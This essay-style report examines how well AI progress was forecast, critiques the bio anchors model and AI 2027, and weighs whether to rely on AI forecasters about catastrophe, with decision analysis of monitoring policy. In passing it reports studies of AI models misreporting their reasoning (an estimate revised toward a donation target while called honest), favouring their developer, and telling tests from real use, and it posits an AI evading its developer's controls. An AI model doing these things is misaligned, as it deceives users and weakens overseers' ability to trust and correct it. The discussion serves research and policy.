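AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of the scenario's creators estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

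One of the scenario's errors was an incorrectly drawn graph of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph's curve, but 104% as fast as the central path of the model that should have produced it. Someone who checked only the graph would have wrongly concluded that the model overestimated the speed of progress.

Some individual forecasts were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model from OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025, which did not happen. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were usually only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

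Forecasts can also be too low on one measure and too high on another. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### Where the biological anchors model went wrong

When a forecast is a single number, it is hard to tell which step of the reasoning failed. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model of 2020 has separate inputs, so researchers can check each one. It estimates when AI developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), in three steps:

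1. Estimate how much computation training AGI would take, by averaging several guesses that rely on biology. One uses the computing capacity of a human brain, and another uses all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history.
2. Estimate how fast the available computation grows each year, from rising spending and falling prices.
3. Add the gains from better algorithms, which make each unit of computation go further, and find the year in which the total reaches the requirement.

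The model's central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why that now looks about 20 years too late. It draws on a 2025 report by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's model and of a later version by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. (Davidson's semi-informative priors were a separate method.) The table gives approximate yearly growth. The models' figure for computation is calculated from the other two.

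| Input | Models | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Suppose AGI requires a trillionfold increase in computation and algorithmic efficiency combined. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, this takes about 22 years, and at 10.7 times a year it takes about 12. Correcting only the growth rate of computation shortens the estimate from 22 years to 18, while correcting only that of algorithms shortens it to 13. When Crox put the later data into Davidson's version, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

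The biological assumptions affected the result less than critics expected. The highest and lowest estimates of the computation needed roughly canceled out, and using only the most plausible estimate gives nearly the same result.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, which found that matching the performance of a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation in 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She suspected that progress on such a narrow task would overstate progress toward AGI, so she assumed a slower rate. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between her estimate and the later one. The rest is the difference between the paper's figure and the later estimate.

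More measurements of the same kind would not have helped. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching an old classifier was an easy task. Cotra needed data on the hardest tasks of the day. She had written that she spent the least time on this input, so a better search in 2020 might have changed the estimate. It is safer to conclude that she could have known how much the answer depended on this input.

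The model was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those many people now expect. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. Using a range of 1.3 to 3.0 for algorithms would have made early dates much more likely without any new evidence.

Other forecasters also underestimated algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives superforecasters' estimates from the 2022 tournament, which correspond to algorithmic gains of about 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, against Epoch AI's range of 1.6 to 4.5. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Cotra's model was much closer to what happened with spending.

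### Telling exponential growth from growth with a ceiling

Many forecasts of AI depend on whether a rising curve will keep rising or level off. Early measurements usually cannot answer this. Let E be the value on an exponential curve and K the ceiling. The standard curve that levels off, the logistic, has the value

E/(1 + E/K).

A logistic curve and an exponential curve can start out nearly the same. When the exponential reaches 1% of the logistic's ceiling, the logistic is about 1% below it, and at 10% of the ceiling it is about 9% below. But when the exponential reaches ten times the ceiling, the logistic is only one eleventh as high.

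Suppose each measurement has an error of about 20%. A forecaster who knew the exact exponential would need about 20 independent measurements near 10% of the ceiling for the 9% gap to reach twice its standard error. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the starting level and growth rate from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can fit most of the bend. With measurements spread evenly in time as the curve rises from 0.1% to 10% of the ceiling, the forecaster would need about 1,200.

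Evidence about the ceiling on growth helps a forecaster more than additional points on the curve. Sometimes the ceiling is known, as with the maximum score on a test. For revenue, a forecaster can estimate it from how much customers spend on the work that AI could do. Evidence about what drives the growth also helps. If chips, electricity or money for training will run short at a particular scale, growth is likely to slow there even if the curve has not yet bent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for instance, lengthened their timelines because they expect training computation and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

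Knowing the highest possible score on a test doesn't tell forecasters when AI systems will reach it. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey thought SWE-bench scores were on the steep part of their growth curve and would soon approach 90%, but scores had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. A system may also keep improving after it gets every question right, so a test's highest possible score is not a limit on ability.

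### Whether these are ordinary misses

Some people see nothing unusual in this record. Forecasters miss in every field, and a list of surprises compiled afterward will include the worst misses and leave out many forecasts that were about right. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted 32 milestones. Six years later, it was hard to conclude anything about the overall pace other than "just right". The tournament's surprising AI results also came from a set of 38 resolved questions, and anyone who answers that many will see a few unlikely things happen.

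Forecasters made ordinary mistakes. They used an old revenue figure, averaged two trends, or took a growth rate from an unrepresentative task. We can explain these mistakes without a theory of why people cannot understand AI.

Ordinary errors can still lean in one direction. Superforecasters in 2022, AI researchers in 2024 and the institute's panel in 2025 all underestimated AI progress in mathematics. The same acceleration made all three wrong, so their errors are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than three independent errors would be. The AI Digest's respondents expected rapid progress and were close on most benchmarks, while AI 2027 predicted progress that was too fast. These results support putting more weight on recent trends, but not raising every forecast by a fixed amount.

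### Why people still disagree about the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks. Their records on AI progress therefore did not show whose view of AI risk was more credible.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI results, assigning a higher probability to each. Together, the four results favor the experts by between 4 to 1, if one cause produced them all, and 65 to 1, if the results were independent. They are evidence about how fast AI improves, but they do not test whether fast improvement leads to catastrophe.

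In 2023, the institute also tried to find out what would resolve the disagreement by running an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The concerned group consisted of experts, and the skeptical group was mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the 22 participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. The institute published the results in 2024.

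| Group | Median chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

One of the best near-term questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

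A made-up example shows how answering a good question can do little to settle a disagreement about AI risk. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 0.12%. The concerned person thinks a particular finding has a 50% chance of appearing, and would move to 30% if it did and 10% if it did not. The skeptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 0.3% or 0.1%. The gap between them would grow from about 20 points to about 30 if the finding appeared, and shrink to about 10 if it did not. In both cases, the concerned person's estimate would be 100 times the skeptic's.

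The groups' forecasts were closer for the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage, and about how much the world usually changes in a century. Sharing all the evidence may not settle such a dispute if people interpret it differently.

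Since then, both camps have come to expect more from AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 and from April and May 2026. In the later answers, both groups thought it more likely that by 2040 AI would rank with the technologies of a millennium, such as agriculture. Someone can expect an impact that large without expecting a catastrophe. Disagreement also remains large. In the institute's expert panel, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

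### Forecasting the politics of AI

Questions about risk also depend on what governments and the public do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI capabilities well have no comparable record on politics, and that politics will increasingly determine how AI turns out. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over other people.)

Nardo's main example is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-creator of AI 2027, about the years to 2026. He correctly expected chatbots to develop into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents, and he was roughly right about the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological systems, and AI that shifted people's political views. These mostly did not happen as he described. AI 2027 has a similar pattern so far.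 Nardo thinks its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it expected China to centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and they still compete with each other.

Nardo's explanation is that capabilities have followed smooth trends that forecasters can extend, but they have no such trend for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. If so, more benchmark data would not improve the political forecasts, because it is the wrong kind of evidence.

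The claim is plausible, but it relies mainly on two forecasts that share an author. The AI Digest survey offers some support, since its respondents predicted benchmarks well but overestimated public concern about technology threefold. However, their revenue forecasts were also off by half, even though revenue is an economic quantity with a measurable trend. How hard a question is to forecast may therefore depend on how steady the trend is rather than on whether the subject is technical.

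Nardo also notes that the AI Futures Project's models take the political response as an outside input. Even if the technical parts of such a model had a perfect record, that input would be untested, and forecasters using the model would still have to estimate it some other way.

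## Deciding how far to rely on AI forecasters for transformative AI and catastrophe

The answer to a question such as "Will AI cause a global catastrophe by 2040?" depends on technical trends, the behavior of future AI systems, and the reactions of governments. An AI forecaster will answer with one number, which doesn't show which parts of the question it can forecast well. It makes more sense to divide the question and decide how much weight an AI forecast deserves on each part.

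### Splitting the question into links

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the outcome as a chain of events, each conditional on the ones before it, so that the chances multiply to the chance of the whole chain.
2. Give each link a range that covers what informed people believe.
3. Label each link by its main source of error. Ask whether evidence within reach would narrow the range, whether people who have read the same evidence still disagree, and whether the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.
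4. Send the information-limited links to AI forecasters and treat the others differently.

The example below is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of the real risk.

| Link | Main source of error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035, a developer has an AI system that can do nearly all of its research | Missing information | 40–60% |
| If so, the system acts against the developer's wishes and gets around its controls | Judgment or model | 1–50% |
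| If so, people fail to stop it before it causes a catastrophe | Decisions not yet made, which forecasts may influence | 10–50% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.04% and multiplying the highest gives 15%, a 375-fold range. If an AI forecaster read everything published about the first link and correctly settled on 50%, the result would still run from 0.05% to 12.5%, a 250-fold range. Narrowing the second link from 1–50% to 5–25% would cut the range to 38-fold, even with the first link unchanged.

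The AI forecaster performed well in this example, but most of the uncertainty was elsewhere. The second and third links are also conditional questions, on which AI forecasters have done worse than on ordinary ones.

More searching may not settle even the first link. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that developers keep much of what they know about their models private. Leading companies also use internal systems more capable than their public ones. An AI forecaster cannot find this evidence by searching the web, so developers would have to disclose it. Some governments have begun to require disclosure through rules on transparency and incident reporting.

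Splitting a question can also introduce errors. Ten links at 80% each multiply to 11%, so a forecaster who keeps adding plausible requirements can make almost anything look unlikely. The chain above also covers only one route to catastrophe. The forecaster would need a separate chain for the risk that a person uses AI to make a biological weapon, and would then have to add the two risks, allowing for overlap.

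### What AI forecasters can do with the other links

An AI forecaster can still help with links that it cannot forecast reliably. The evidence for this help comes mostly from short-term questions.

An AI forecaster can work through several explanations at once. For the second link, one explanation is that training rewards systems for deceiving their overseers, and another is that controls improve as fast as the systems do. The forecaster could give a separate probability under each explanation, so that a person could see which assumption produces the high probabilities. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here shows that this improves forecasts of AI risk. The essay *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes existing AI scenarios as more illustrative than comprehensive.

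The closest evidence is about combining different language models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions. The best team used four models. Removing Grok 4, which ranked third on its own, hurt the team more than removing any other model because its forecasts differed from the others'. The researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so the gain is probably somewhat exaggerated.

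Their system also limits every combined forecast to between 5% and 95%. This protects it from huge penalties for confident mistakes, but also prevents it from ever reporting a 1% risk. Anyone who asks an AI forecaster about a rare catastrophe should first find out whether it has such a limit.

AI forecasters can also state their assumptions. When Yuan and colleagues (2026) reconciled forecasts of related questions, most of the improvement depended on the written reasoning, which is evidence that it contains useful information. But the reasoning may not reveal what produced the number. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold.

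In one run, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was 40 million or less. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised the inputs until the answer was 36 million, and repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Written reasoning therefore gives others a useful list of assumptions to check, but it is weak evidence of how the model chose its answer.

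Checking whether related forecasts are consistent is the best-supported of these uses. Someone could ask an AI forecaster for the probability of each step in a chain of events, given the earlier steps, and separately for the probability of the whole chain. If the step probabilities multiply to 1.5% but the direct answer is 6%, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and we can know that without waiting until 2035.

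Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured contradictions among a model's probabilities by calculating the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. All 15 models tested gave contradictory probabilities. One gave chances of 40% and 38.33% to two ranges of a share's return but 81.67% to the two combined, which should have been 78.33%. Contradictions grew when questions linked two shares or several days, which is a bad sign for forecasts that depend on long chains of conditional events.

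Models with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who never contradicts themselves but is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Longer reasoning may not make a model more consistent, since *Latent Coherence* (2026) found no association between the two in tests of seven leading models.

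Repairing contradictions is harder than finding them. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradiction, but this did not reduce other kinds or improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed every contradiction by moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which improved the Brier score by about 3%. A model they trained for the task cut contradictions by only 82% to 90% but improved the score about three times as much. An untrained model given the same task removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. Their tests did not cover conditional probabilities, so they do not show whether any of these methods would repair a chain like the one above.

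AI forecasters can also look for precursors and write better questions. FutureSearch's researchers tested both in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). For each of 500 questions, an AI system wrote three to five smaller questions whose answers would bear on the main one, then researched and forecast them. This improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, though part of the gain could come from researching the smaller questions two days later. All the main questions resolved within about ten weeks, so the result does not show that AI can find the precursors of a catastrophe years ahead.

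The evidence on AI's ability to write forecasting questions is stronger. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then rejected the poor or duplicate ones, leaving 1,499. The researchers estimate that they would have to cancel about 4% of these because of flaws or missing data, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. Expert forecasters accepted about three-quarters of a sample and rejected most of the rest as trivial.

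Good questions about AI risk are hard to write because the concepts are vague. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five working definitions of human-level AI. Several overlapping questions can capture a vague concept better than one, but people find them laborious to write and dull to answer. AI systems could do much of the writing and answering. A person still has to check that the questions matter to a decision, because according to the same essay, most forecasting questions about AI do not.

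### How relying on AI forecasters could go wrong

People may trust an AI system's forecast about catastrophe because the system did well on elections and share prices. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. Many respondents added that AI does well on questions with plentiful data and struggles on those with sparse data, so beating the benchmark would mean less than it seemed to.

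Habits that work on short-term questions may even be harmful on long-term ones. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, it almost never happens within three months. A system trained on many such questions will learn to expect delay, which is a poor guide to 15-year questions because many delayed plans will have happened by then.

Until a rare disaster happens, which can take a long time, a forecaster who always rules it out will score better than one who gives it some probability.

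People's reactions to machines may make this worse. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the public will accept a figure like 11% more readily from an AI than from a person, because a precise number sounds natural coming from a machine. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems without enough scrutiny. They mention "reliance drills", which test whether an organization's staff notice when an AI system is wrong.

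Asking several AI systems provides less protection than it seems to. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. If k forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent forecasters would. For these three models, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

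This calculation exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Three forecasters who all correctly say 30% will have perfectly correlated errors without making any mistake. But the three models also overestimated the frequency of events by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared error.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their joint market was slightly less accurate than a single agent. If many governments and companies consult the same system about AI risk, their agreement will provide almost no extra evidence. Spiro found no sign that Metaculus's human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting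 an effect as small as the one it estimated.

AI systems and their developers may also have a stake in the answer. Betley and colleagues asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned possibly investing in an AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's models did not favor OpenAI in this way, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate.

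The researchers stress that many of these effects are small and that they developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results cannot rank the companies fairly. Other studies find the same kind of preference. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) puts xAI's models at 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no favoritism toward the model's own company) to 1 (complete favoritism). *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that answers still favored options associated with the model about 65% of the time after an attempt to reduce the bias.

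Betley and colleagues did not ask about catastrophe. But the second link in the example is whether a system like the forecaster will escape its developer's control, and the developer has a commercial interest in a low probability. A buyer can ask the question several times with a different company's name each time and reject any forecast that changes when it should not. This test would miss a bias in favor of AI in general, which would be the same whichever company was named.

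### The cases for and against relying on them

AI forecasters are faster and cheaper than human ones. Astral Codex Ten estimates that hiring a team of human superforecasters for one question would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, while an AI system takes minutes. De Neufville argues that the lower cost could change how people use forecasts. A decision maker needs to know why something is likely, what would make it less likely and how the alternatives compare. Bringing people together to answer all these questions is usually too slow and expensive.

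Supporters can also say that nobody has a better method. People have no scored record on AI catastrophe either, and most of them have underestimated AI's progress. *Hurdles* mainly lists reasons for doubt, but it concludes that forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways people have tried to understand the future of AI, such as books, think-tank reports and deference to prominent thinkers. AI forecasters are also still improving quickly. Astral Codex Ten puts the rate at 0.9 points a month on a Metaculus scale where the best professionals score about 36.

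The case against relying on AI forecasters here is that nobody has scored any forecaster on questions like these. AI systems became good forecasters by answering questions, learning the outcomes and adjusting. Nobody can do this for catastrophes, and *Hurdles* notes that some of the most important questions resolve only when it is too late to use the answer. The essay also quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell toward chance about five years out. A later study of 25-year forecasts found a Brier score of 0.07, but it covered slow-moving variables, for which assuming no change often works well.

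A deeper objection is that the right explanation may be one nobody has considered. *Hurdles* cites the rise of large language models, which people who had thought about AI for years failed to predict. An AI forecaster learns from what people have written, and reading more of it may only increase its confidence in the wrong explanations.

Supporters argue that AI forecasters are no worse than other unscored forecasters. That is a reason to consult them, but not to trust a precise number, such as 2% rather than 10%. The opponents' argument applies equally to a human panel's number, so it is not a reason to replace the AI with people. AI forecasts are useful for the links in the chain that resemble scored questions, but a forecast for the whole chain should have little influence on the decision.

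Each side has named evidence that would matter to it. Astral Codex Ten expects it to be clear within two years whether AI forecasters level off near the best people or go well beyond them. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's longer-range questions, which require more judgment, have not resolved yet, so good AI scores on them should reduce its doubts. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can already check forecasts on these questions for contradictions, and can score them once the questions resolve.

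A fair test for both sides would record AI forecasts now for the precursors of each link, with deadlines from 2027 to 2030, and compare their accuracy with that of a human panel and a simple extension of current trends. Opponents should become less confident in their position if the AI does better on the questions where it departs from the trend, and supporters should if it does no better than the trend. One burst of progress can decide many questions at once, so the test needs to run for several years and cover varied topics.

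### Acting without a precise probability

Someone who cannot narrow an estimate of 0.04–15% still has to decide what to do. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend robust decision making for such cases. Analysts usually forecast the most likely future and pick the best policy for it. In robust decision making, they start with the policies, test each one against many plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails, and then change it to deal with those failures. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions when experts are sure to be surprised can lead to bad decisions and undermine trust.

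Suppose a government is considering restrictions on training the most powerful AI systems. The numbers below are also invented. A catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, and its chance is either 15% or 0.04%, the two ends of the earlier range. The restrictions cost 200 units. They remove 80% of the risk if they work, but only 10% if development moves to other countries.

The government could also spend 20 units on monitoring and impose the restrictions only after a warning. Monitoring gives a timely warning nine times out of ten if the risk is high, and a false alarm one time in ten if the risk is low. The table shows the expected total cost of each policy.

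| Future | Do nothing | Restrict now | Monitor, restrict after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, restrictions work | 1,500 | 500 | 620 |
| High risk, restrictions barely work | 1,500 | 1,550 | 1,565 |
| Low risk, restrictions work | 4 | 201 | 44 |
| Low risk, restrictions barely work | 4 | 204 | 44 |
| Largest regret | 1,000 | 200 | 120 |

A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Doing nothing has a regret of 1,000 units if the risk is high and restrictions would have worked. Restricting now has a regret of about 200 if the risk is low. Monitoring has the smallest worst-case regret, so it is the choice under the minimax regret rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this rule to compare climate policies when there is no agreement on how likely each model of the climate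 and economy is to be right.

The choice required judgments, such as how large each loss would be, but not a probability for each future. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 times as large, restricting now would have by far the smallest worst-case regret. If the restrictions caused a loss of 2,000 units, doing nothing would be best in every future. People who believe they disagree about the probability of catastrophe may instead disagree about the size of these losses.

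The result also depends on how well the monitoring works. If it caught fewer than about 82% of the high-risk cases in time, restricting now would have the smaller worst-case regret. That standard is demanding, since Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how AI systems behave in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in ineffective policies while waiting may leave society exposed, but they make no specific recommendation. Monitoring eases this dilemma only if it provides evidence early enough to prevent the harm.

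A warning does little good if the government spends a year debating what it means, so people should agree in advance on what measurement counts as a trigger, who makes it and what action follows. For the second link, the trigger might be an outside evaluator finding that a system had disabled its monitoring during ordinary work. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% can agree on whether this has happened, because it is an observation.

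Companies have taken up a version of this idea. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such measures are voluntary, and competition gives companies a reason to weaken them. A threshold is more credible if someone other than the developer measures whether a model has crossed it, and if the developer cannot change it alone.

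AI forecasters are well suited to predicting whether a system will cross a measurable threshold within six months, because that question is much closer to the ones they have been scored on. The government can use the forecast to prepare staff and legal powers before it needs them. It should still measure whether the system has crossed the threshold, and it has to consider that publishing a forecast may change what developers do.

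The remaining decision is how much to spend on detection. Engineers and economists calculate the value of perfect information. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) defines this as the difference between the best result when the decision maker knows the true state of the world and the best result without that knowledge. Suppose restrictions would work and a government thinks the high-risk and low-risk futures are equally likely. Without more information, its best choice is to restrict now, at an average cost of 350 units. With perfect information, it would restrict only if the risk were high, which would lower the average cost to 252 units, so perfect information is worth 98 units.

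This calculation needs only a rough probability. Perfect monitoring would be worth its cost of 20 units to anyone who puts the chance of the high-risk future between 2% and 90%. The imperfect monitoring in the table is still the cheapest of the three policies for anyone who puts that chance between 4% and 57%, which corresponds to an overall chance of catastrophe between about 0.7% and 8.5%. People who will never agree on the risk can therefore agree to pay for monitoring. Most of the money should go to gathering evidence about the second link, where the estimates differ 50-fold, by giving independent evaluators access to developers' systems and incident records.
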